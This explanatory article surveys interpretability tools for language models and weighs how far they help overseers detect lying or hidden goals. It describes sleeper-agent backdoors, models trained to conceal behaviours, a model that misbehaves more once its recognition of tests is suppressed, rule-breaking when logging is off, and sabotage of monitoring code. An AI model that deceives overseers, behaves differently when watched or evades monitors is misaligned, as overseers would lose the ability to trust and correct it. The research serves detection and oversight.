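# Transparency tools for neural networks: how well they reveal what a model believes and predict what it will do

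## What transparency tools read inside a network

Researchers use transparency tools, also called interpretability tools, to turn a neural network's internal numbers into claims about what it represents, why it produced an output, or what it will do next. They apply these tools mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Engineers decide how such a model learns, but training sets the billions of weights that determine its behaviour, and nobody can read a goal or a rule directly off those weights.

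An overseer who wants to know whether a model will lie or break a rule can use two kinds of methods. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. The overseer questions the target model (the model under examination) and studies its replies. White-box methods, which include transparency tools, also use what the network computes in between. Transparency tools are most appealing when a model's answer, such as a reassuring one, might have little to do with the computation behind it. Whether an overseer can learn more from them than from good questioning is still disputed.

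The probe, the oldest of these tools, had its heyday between 2016 and 2019, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The logit lens dates from 2020, sparse autoencoders had been scaled to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, and circuit tracing followed in 2025.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and produces one new token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin".

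The first step turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$. The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between token positions, for example from "Dallas" to "is". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and often supplies facts. Each layer adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token.

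After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, which form the next-token distribution. The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

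Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, so the residual stream alone yields about 6.5 million numbers before the model produces a word, and every tool below discards nearly all of them.

A chain of thought is text that a model writes on the way to its answer, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." Each written token becomes input for the next, so the text can carry intermediate results forward. Anyone with black-box access can read it, because it is ordinary output. The model writes no chain of thought on the Dallas prompt, so if it uses Texas as an intermediate step, it does so within its layers while producing a single token. Even a written chain of thought is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer than it appears, because models can write fluent reasons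 that do not match the computation behind the answer.

### What each tool returns for one prompt

Lindsey and colleagues ran circuit tracing on the Dallas prompt. The readouts for the other tools are hypothetical and only illustrate the format.

The linear probe is the simplest of them. A researcher collects activations from many prompts, labels each one (say, "about Texas" or "not about Texas") and fits a small classifier:

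$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

Fitting sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ converts the result into a probability. At test time the probe takes one activation, perhaps the one at "is", and returns one number, such as 0.97 for "about Texas". A common shortcut subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and scores new activations by how far they lie along the difference. The main weakness, as Barez and colleagues stress, is that a property can be decodable from an activation without any later layer using it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the label, such as talk of ranches. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 refitting the probe on random labels and distrusting it if it does nearly as well on those. Even with such checks, someone has to think of the property before fitting a probe for it.

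The logit lens needs no labels. It applies the model's own output step too early,

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

and returns, for each layer, the tokens that would rank highest if computation stopped there. One would hope to see "Texas" near the top in the middle layers and "Austin" later. But the middle layers need not use the same coordinates as the last one. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), show a case in which the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the model GPT-Neo-2.7B. Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. Since they train the correction to match the final prediction, however, it is apt to show "Austin" early and skip "Texas". The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*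 (2026), corrects the coordinates in another way. It multiplies the activation by a matrix that holds the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer, over a thousand prompts. That brings out more intermediate concepts, though the readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers and cover only concepts that fit into a single token.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from a different difficulty. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so a list of active neurons explains little. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from it. In the standard form, training minimises

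$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using many entries. Each entry is a feature, and people or another language model label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. For the activation at "Dallas", the SAE might return "Texas places: 8.1; large US cities: 5.4". The labels look authoritative, and they deserve some suspicion. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs with different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. There is also absorption: a general "Texas" feature may stay inactive on exactly this prompt because a narrower "Dallas" feature has taken over part of its direction. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence of a missing concept.

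Gradient attribution moves from what an activation contains to what contributed to the answer. The researcher picks a number to explain, for instance the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", and computes how much a small change in each input or component would move it. The result is a score per token, presumably high for "Dallas" and "capital" and low for "Fact". A more direct but expensive test is activation patching. Run the prompt again with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", copy the activation of one component $n$ from that run into the original run, and measure the change:

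$$c(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the Dallas prompt, $x'$ the Oakland prompt and $\mathcal{L}$ the chosen number. Every component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

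Attribution patching relies on a gradient, which measures only the local slope. Where the curve is flat, the estimate is near zero even if a full swap would change the answer, and these errors accumulate in deep networks. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) presents relevance patching, which keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient computed by passing the output backwards under stricter rules. These rules treat the worst-behaved parts, such as attention weights and the divisor in normalisation layers, as constants. In the test prompts, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model had to name the recipient. Over 100 such prompts, for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching correlated with real activation patching at 0.006 and relevance patching at 0.956. This is the paper's most striking comparison, and the gap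 is narrower for attention outputs. Even a perfect score would only rank components relative to one chosen contrast, without describing what "Dallas" contributed.

Circuit tracing tries to supply that description. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from sparse features that can each write to all later layers. For a single prompt, the method produces a graph of active features, connected by edges with weights $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activity of the source feature times its connection to the target. On the Dallas prompt, with 30 million features available, Lindsey and colleagues found "Dallas" features feeding "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features promoted "say Austin", alongside a shortcut that bypassed Texas. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group in the original model, the "Texas" features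 weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they swapped the "Texas" features for "California" ones, it produced "Sacramento". This is good evidence for a real intermediate step, but the example is a selected success, since they report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller test model, the replacement's top token matched the original's only half the time, on a set that left out the easy tokens. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed the model copying the letter of the correct option but not how it had identified that option.

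A steering vector writes to the network where the other tools mainly read. Researchers typically compute it as a difference of averages and add it, at some strength $\alpha$, while the model runs:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{California}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{Texas}], \qquad \tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction changes its behaviour, ideally so that it writes "Sacramento" where it would have written "Austin". A direction that works on one set of prompts can fail on another, and it may shift several features at once, so a successful push does not show that the model normally reaches its answer that way.

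Two newer tools, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, return whole sentences about an activation.

### Three claims that come apart

A tool's output can support three kinds of claim, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the model represents X or, more strongly, believes it. A model that processes the sentence "Dallas is in Ohio" must represent its content in some form, even if it doesn't believe it. The second is that the model will do Y on an input nobody has tried yet. The third is that changing Z, in the input or inside the network, would change what the model does.

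The gaps are visible in a case where the answer is known. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by applying a hidden rule to ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the fields include the level of oversight, whether logging is on, a risk estimate, the user's authorisation and whether tools are available. The rule might be to answer "yes" only when oversight is low, logging is off and risk exceeds 70.

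The prompt states the user's authorisation, so a probe could probably read it from the activations with near-perfect accuracy. But the network's decision rule ignores that field, so the probe's output, though correct about what the model represents, doesn't help predict the decision or identify what would change it. In a second case, the test cases where tools are available happen, by chance, to be exactly those where the rule gives "yes". An observer could then predict every decision in that batch from tool access alone, but would learn nothing about the network's internal state, and switching tool access off would not change the decisions. Finally, a vector that raises the score of the word "yes" could be added at the last layer, strongly enough to turn every answer into "yes". The vector would cause that change, but this wouldn't help predict what the unaltered model would decide next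 or show what it represents about oversight.

Zhong and colleagues distinguish task representation, the trace that the fields and their values leave in the activations, from decision computation, the part that drives the output. Probes, lenses and SAE features mainly provide evidence about representation. Patching and steering test causes, at least under the conditions of the experiment. Testing how well a tool predicts behavior requires making forecasts about new inputs and counting how many come true.

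### Models with a known secret, and how to score a detector

To test a detector of hidden behaviour, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour is already known, so they make them. A model organism, a term from biology, is a model deliberately trained to have a known property so that others can study it or try to find it. The *Pando* models are model organisms with an exact rule as ground truth.

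In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret political loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. Some copies trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. Others trained on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that conceals something. The researchers therefore added a second stage, in which an automated questioner drew out confessions, another model rewrote the replies to remove them, and the target model trained on the rewritten replies. Combining the 14 behaviours, the two kinds of training data and two training methods for the second stage gives 56 models.

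Narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in a network, and a tool that detects them may find nothing in a model that picked up a bad behavior during ordinary training. An early success illustrates the problem. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model organism that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and switches to a harmful policy when it gives 2024. They built a probe from pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. None of the pairs contained the trigger, but the probe still identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. They attribute this to triggered and untriggered activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them, which makes the result less impressive.

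AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. The invented counts below, for a lie detector that scores 100 lies and 1,000 honest answers, show how AUROC relates to two other common measures.

| Detector score | Lies | Honest answers |
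|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 40 | 190 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 800 |

The AUROC is about 0.84. This is the share of all pairings of a lie with an honest answer in which the lie scores higher, counting pairs in the same band as half. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to pick one. Flagging every answer that scores 0.5 or higher catches 80 of the 100 lies, a true-positive rate of 80%, but also flags 200 of the 1,000 honest answers, a false-positive rate of 20%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, here (80% + 80%) / 2 = 80%. The averaging matters because the classes are unequal. A detector that never flags anything is right on 1,000 of the 1,100 cases, which gives it a plain accuracy of 91% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

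The third measure fixes the false-positive rate in advance, often at 1%, and reports the share of positives the detector still catches. In the table, a 1% rate means flagging only scores above 0.9, which lowers the true-positive rate to 40%. This is usually the most useful measure for monitoring at scale, because lies may be rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, the strict threshold flags 40 of them along with 999 honest answers, so about 4% of the alarms are real. The looser threshold catches 80 of the lies but also flags 19,980 honest answers.

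## What makes a tool useful for oversight

To be useful for oversight, a tool should tell an overseer more than the best black-box method does on the same budget. It should also have measured error rates, keep working on cases unlike those it was developed on, and produce output an investigator can act on. A detector can separate lies from honest answers on a labelled test set and still be useless to an overseer, for example if a few well-chosen questions would have revealed just as much, or if it raises so many false alarms that nobody follows them up. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives researchers a similar checklist, which includes beating standard baselines such as prompting and testing on large models with non-synthetic data.

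### Better than asking

A white-box tool can get credit in an evaluation for information that prompting alone would have revealed. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. Suppose an investigator reads the SAE features of a model with a secret political loyalty and names the loyalty within an hour. The model might have confessed if the investigator had spent that hour asking questions, as many of the *AuditBench* models did before their second stage of training. Evaluators can control for this by giving a second investigator the same transcript, the same number of queries and any explanation the model offers, but no tool. The tool's uplift is the difference between the two investigators' results.

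Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on uplift. Someone has to predict a model's yes-or-no decision on an input they have not tried, and the proposition uses these quantities:

- $X$ is the new input, and $Y$ is the model's decision on it, coded 0 or 1.
- $D$ is the transcript so far: the inputs already tried and the model's answers.
- $V$ is any explanation the model has given in words.
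- $W$ is the output of the white-box tool.
- $A_0$ is the highest accuracy any prediction rule could reach from $D$, $V$ and $X$. $A_W$ is the highest it could reach with $W$ as well.

The gain from the tool then obeys

$$0 \le A_W - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}{2}}$$

The term $I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)$ is the conditional mutual information, the average amount of information $W$ adds about $Y$ once $D$, $V$ and $X$ are known. It is measured here in nats, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. A tool that supplies 0.02 nats can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$, or ten percentage points, for example from 70% to 80%.

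The proof starts with the best rule, which always guesses the likelier answer. Its accuracy is one half plus the average distance between its probability of "yes" and one half. Seeing $W$ changes that probability, and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality limits each change to the square root of half the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities with and without $W$ differ. The average of that divergence is the conditional mutual information, and averaging before taking the root can't make the limit smaller.

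Under this bound, a little information can improve accuracy substantially. The 0.02 nats are only about 3% of the information in a coin toss, but a tool that turns a 50:50 guess into a 60:40 one supplies just that much and raises accuracy by ten points. In other cases the bound is loose. Suppose an observer is 90% sure of "yes", and the tool moves that to either 80% or 100%, with equal chance. The tool has supplied 0.075 nats, for which the bound allows a gain of 19 points. But the observer guesses "yes" in both cases, so accuracy does not improve.

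The proposition is most useful when the readout adds no information. That happens if the transcript and the model's explanation already settle the decision, or if the observer can simply run the model on $X$. An uplift figure therefore means little unless it comes with the query budget. Zhong and colleagues found in their tests that the best tools' advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. The lower limit of zero assumes an ideal predictor, who ignores a worthless readout. Real investigators sometimes follow a misleading one, so measured uplift can be negative.

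A transparency tool may be the better choice simply because it needs less computation than the alternatives. A probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, so it can check every message with almost no extra computation, while having a second language model read each message would take much more. The 2023 post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is therefore too sweeping when it argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

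### What an alarm is worth

Take again 100 lies among 100,000 messages, this time with a better detector, which catches 75% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest messages. It raises 75 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so the chance that a flagged message is a lie is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.001}{0.75 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.07$$

About 7% of the alarms are real. The numbers are invented, but the error rates are close to those of a well-known probe. After *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) corrected the probe's threshold, it caught 73% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

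Whether 7% is good enough depends on what the overseer wants from the detector. Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute distinguish two hopes. The weak hope is that a lie detector can serve as one auditing aid among several, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Their example is the claim that, with at least 95% probability, a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

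The invented detector does well on the weak hope. A flagged message is 70 times likelier to be a lie than a random one, and reviewers who read 1,074 messages instead of 100,000 still find three quarters of the lies. They could also pass the flagged messages to a second detector with the same error rates. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, the second misses another 19 lies, but 56 lies and only 10 honest messages remain, so 85% of the final alarms are real. If both detectors make mistakes on the same messages, perhaps because both flag fiction as lying, the second adds almost nothing. A white-box tool that is no more accurate than a careful reader of the text can therefore be valuable, provided it makes its mistakes on different messages.

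The strong hope requires a much lower false-alarm rate. For 95% of the first detector's alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.004%, or one in 25,000 honest messages. Just measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of honest examples.

To be confident that a model lacks a hidden goal, an overseer needs a lie detector with a low miss rate. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has such a goal and asks the model about it. The model denies it, and the detector doesn't flag the denial as a lie. If the detector misses 25% of lies, the probability that the model has the goal falls only to about 20%. Getting it down to 5% would take a miss rate of roughly 5%. Asking again helps if the misses are independent, but not if the detector can't recognize the way this particular model lies.

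Cooney and colleagues give reasons for pursuing each hope. The weak hope is worth pursuing because an overseer ultimately wants to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes, and because even an honest model might not be aware enough of a bad goal to report it. They also see a case for the strong hope, since the most dangerous kind of misalignment may require a model to stay aware of its goal across many conversations to follow a consistent plan without getting caught. One harmful action could be a mistake that will not recur, but evidence that the model also held a goal behind the action would be a much better reason to expect more harm. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods and that the weak one remains plausible.

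### Unfamiliar cases and usable findings

An error rate describes only the cases it was measured on. The cases that matter most to an overseer are highly capable models that deceive on purpose, and Cooney and colleagues point out that nobody has one to test on. Even with a smaller shift, from models told to lie to models trained to lie, their own detectors did much worse, except for one that reads the chain of thought.

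*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure with SAEs. Researchers identified a feature for refusing requests in activations from chat-formatted text, but it failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of a labeling error that could go unnoticed. A model translating English into Spanish has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron drives the choice of the masculine article, and it fires on every doctor. An auditor who labels the neuron "doctor" will conclude that the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, while one who labels it "male" will conclude that the model just expresses a gender it has already worked out. More data like the training data can't show which label is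 right, because the two concepts coincide there, but a sentence about a man with another job could.

For this reason, Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The claim "this neuron represents doctors" is falsifiable only if its author says which inputs would prove it wrong. Many published features fall short because changing one affects several behaviours at once, has different effects on similar inputs, or affects a behaviour that other features also influence.

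A claim can pass such tests and still give an investigator nothing to act on. Orgad and colleagues define an action as a decision that someone would not have made without the finding and that serves a purpose outside interpretability research. They rate work by how exactly it specifies the action and how well it tests whether the action helps. "Layers 7 and 9 interact" is of little use to a developer looking for a bug, and a radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on a clinically relevant sign, not which pixels were active. In oversight, a usable finding might be that a model breaks the rules only when logging is off. The investigator can rerun the case with logging on and check whether the model still breaks them.

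Using the noisier tools to suggest hypotheses for other methods to check, as their defenders often propose, is reasonable, but it also needs a baseline. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) re-examines four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Claude Opus, a large language model from Anthropic, could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases is a small sample, and guessing a cause after someone has confirmed it may be easier than finding it during an investigation. Still, the cases show that a correct hypothesis from a tool is not enough to show that the tool improved on what investigators could do without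 it.

### Testing where the answer is known

Transparency tools matter most when nothing else can check their answers. Karvonen and colleagues note that, in the reports Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, researchers used interpretability tools to investigate whether a model suspected it was being tested without writing so, or was silently reasoning about whoever would grade it. Nobody knows the correct answers to these questions, so the reports' conclusions are tentative. Researchers have to test the tools on questions they can answer by other means, even though they don't need the tools for those questions.

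Karvonen and colleagues see no way around this and recommend building good proxies. These are questions of the same form as the real ones, but in settings where an experiment can reveal the answer. An example is why a model did something strange. In their own test, the task is to predict whether a certain edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see the result, so the prediction has no value in itself. They bar the tools from intervening on the model, because that would come close to running the experiment.

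Failure on a proxy is easier to interpret than success. If a tool fails to find an ordinary cause that a prompt edit can expose, there is little reason to trust it to find a concealed one. Success carries over only to the extent that the easy cases resemble the hard ones. Karvonen and colleagues are moderately hopeful that they do, because many of their cases depend on how the model internally represents its input, such as how it interprets an ambiguous sentence.

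The problem is harder for lie detectors because of what Cooney and colleagues call circularity. Anyone who builds a test model for the strong hope has to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. The test therefore includes only lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting, and a detector might do well on all of them and miss the rest.

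### What interpretability is for

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make the most precise case for looking inside a model in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They consider an agent that has an internal model of the world and always takes the decision that this model rates best. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where an observer has watched it. Even with unlimited data from that environment, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new one.

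Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Two in five patients have good blood pressure, and the AI knows exactly how often each treatment succeeds among them and among the rest. Now it has to treat patients who all take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure good. For the three in five who would otherwise have had poor blood pressure, the old data don't show how well either treatment works once it is good. One internal model that fits all the data implies that treatment 1 would succeed in two thirds of these patients and treatment 0 in none. Another that fits equally well implies that treatment 0 would succeed in all of them and treatment 1 in none. Under the first model, the success rates over all patients would be 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. Under the second, they would be 40% and 80%. An AI with the first model would therefore pick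 treatment 1 and an AI with the second would pick treatment 0, even though the two have behaved identically until now.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can do better. In the simplest version, with a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ and no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ in an environment that fixes a variable at $z$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

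$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}0) > 1$$

Here $P_d(z, Y{=}1)$ is how often, under decision $d$ in the old environment, the variable had the value $z$ and the outcome was good. The second term is how often it had that value and the outcome was bad under $d^*$. The condition allows for the worst case, in which $d$ would fail and $d^*$ would succeed in every case the observer has not seen. In the medical example, the sum is 0.6 for treatment 0 and 0.2 for treatment 1, so the observer can rule out neither. The paper calls an agent weakly predictable if an observer can exclude at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can exclude all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety, provided the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

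This is a good argument that an agent's internals could hold information that its past behaviour lacks, but it does not show that any current tool can extract the agent's model of the world. It also applies to an observer who only watches, whereas a black-box tester could present the medical AI with patients on the second drug and see what it does. Behavioural testing is most limited for situations that nobody can stage convincingly, such as a real opportunity to escape oversight.

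*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that internal measurements cannot establish what a model believes unless researchers also study how it behaves across many contexts. Its main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and doesn't change with the practical stakes, whereas acceptance does. A probe that separates true statements from false ones would probably respond to both belief and acceptance. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model behaves.

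Friedman and Duede borrow two analogies from a 2017 critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. The first is that nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would discover flight. The second is about weakly electric fish, which sense objects through an electric field around their bodies. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to signals applied across the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that these broad signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. The lesson for language models is that researchers should use behaviour to decide where to look inside and which stimuli to use. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal tools, but they expect them to supply the smaller part of the answer. Their programme is weakest against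 a model that behaves differently when it detects observation, a possibility they acknowledge.

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that either approach will ever be highly reliable. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* disputes an argument he used to accept, that interpretability is the reliable route because a deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear but would struggle to fake its own computation. Nanda replies that interpretability also fails the standard this argument applies to black-box methods. Tools miss some features and mislabel others, models seem to contain many messy special-case rules, and a capable AI might learn to compute in ways that a given tool can't read. Finding evidence of deception is feasible, but nobody knows how much of a model one has to understand to show that there is none.

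One reader objected that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation so far accounts for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it addresses. Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one layer among several. For example, probes that need little compute could decide which messages get a more intensive check. This is the weak hope, and the arithmetic of the two detectors supports it as long as the layers fail on different cases. Several readers thought he relied too much on another layer, reading the chain of thought, because future models may reason in a form that people can't read. If they do, internal tools will matter more, despite their flaws.

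Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has turned this outlook into a research programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the team no longer aims for a near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. Each project now needs a proxy task, which is an objective test that tracks progress towards a real safety goal, and researchers try the simplest method first. The team changed its approach because of its experience with SAEs. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. It learned what SAEs were good for by testing them on tasks, not from improvements in these scores. The team had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. SAEs proved more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

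The programme's main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. It is still hard to be sure that subtracting such a vector removes only the recognition of a test and does not itself cause some of the misbehaviour.

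In a companion post, Google DeepMind proposes using interpretability to investigate single incidents instead of trying to prove a model safe. For example, investigators could use it to help determine whether a model that inserted a security hole into monitoring code was scheming or confused. This is more promising than scanning every message because scheming is more likely in a suspicious incident than in an average message. Suppose investigators put the chance of scheming at 30% before using a tool with the invented error rates from above. A positive result would raise it to 97%. But this assumes that the tool wrongly flags only 1% of confused models whose actions look malicious, and it probably errs most often on those cases.

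Some people who value understanding for its own sake criticize the pragmatic approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging tools against black-box baselines favors work that improves a metric and eventually eliminates work that produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories in advance, least of all within ten years. Google DeepMind answers that researchers may follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, but must then find a task that could prove their insight wrong. The task can be about understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability* defends the same requirement on scientific grounds, arguing that an insight is supported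 by evidence if it solves even a toy problem that no one could solve without it. The requirement seems right for any tool that an overseer is supposed to rely on now. It is less convincing as a rule for all research, because a partial theory may perform worse than a good prompt for years before it is complete enough to perform better.

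## Tools that turn activations into sentences

A probe returns a number and a lens returns a list of tokens, which a person then has to interpret. Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) are much easier to use because they return English sentences, and most recent tests of transparency tools include at least one of them. But they are also language models, so they can produce a fluent sentence about an activation even when the activation doesn't support it.

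### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues proposed it in *Activation Oracles* (2025) as a general-purpose alternative to more specialised methods. A researcher runs the target model on some text, copies the activation at a chosen token and writes a question about it, such as which language the text is in or whether the model suspects it is being tested. The researcher then inserts the activation into the oracle's residual stream at layer 1, at the position of a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt. The later layers process it like any other part of the prompt.

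The training set has about a million examples, according to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post by researchers who tried the tool on safety tasks. In 600,000 of them, the oracle has to name words that came before or after the activation's position in a document. Any text already contains the right answers, so Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* compares this task to the pre-training of ordinary language models. Another 300,000 examples ask for the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The remaining 60,000 are question-answer pairs, for instance on whether a text expresses positive sentiment.

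In nearly all of this training, the answer is in the text around the activation. An auditor wants answers that aren't in the text, so an oracle is useful only if its skill carries over to those cases. The best evidence that it does comes from *Activation Oracles*, which reports that oracles found hidden goals and knowledge that fine-tuning had put into a model, although nobody had trained the oracles to do that.

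*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* is much less encouraging. It describes two ways an oracle can look better than it is. In text inversion, the oracle works out the words around the activation and answers from those, as any reader of the transcript could. An oracle can also answer from what it learned in its own pre-training. When the target model worked on a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, the oracle could not identify what the model was confused about. It did better at explaining why a reasoning model had backtracked, but a follow-up experiment with edited text suggested that its correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge.

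Oracles did extract real information from activations on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting a weak steering vector before it visibly affected the text. The paper still presents its results as meaningful evidence against the usefulness of released oracles as general safety tools, though it describes the limitations as fixable. Text inversion is a version of the elicitation confounder, since an overseer who has the transcript gains nothing from a tool that reconstructs it. A simple control is to ask the same question without the activation and see whether the answers get worse.

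Later work tried to fix these problems by changing the training data. *Building better activation oracles* describes training on text that the target model wrote, improving the conversational data, feeding in activations from more layers and slightly changing the insertion formula. The developers call the capability gains marginal but find the new oracles much more pleasant to use. The conference version, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, recommends training questions that the activation contains enough information to answer and that the oracle cannot answer just by reconstructing the text. It reports modest but significant reductions in hallucination and vagueness.

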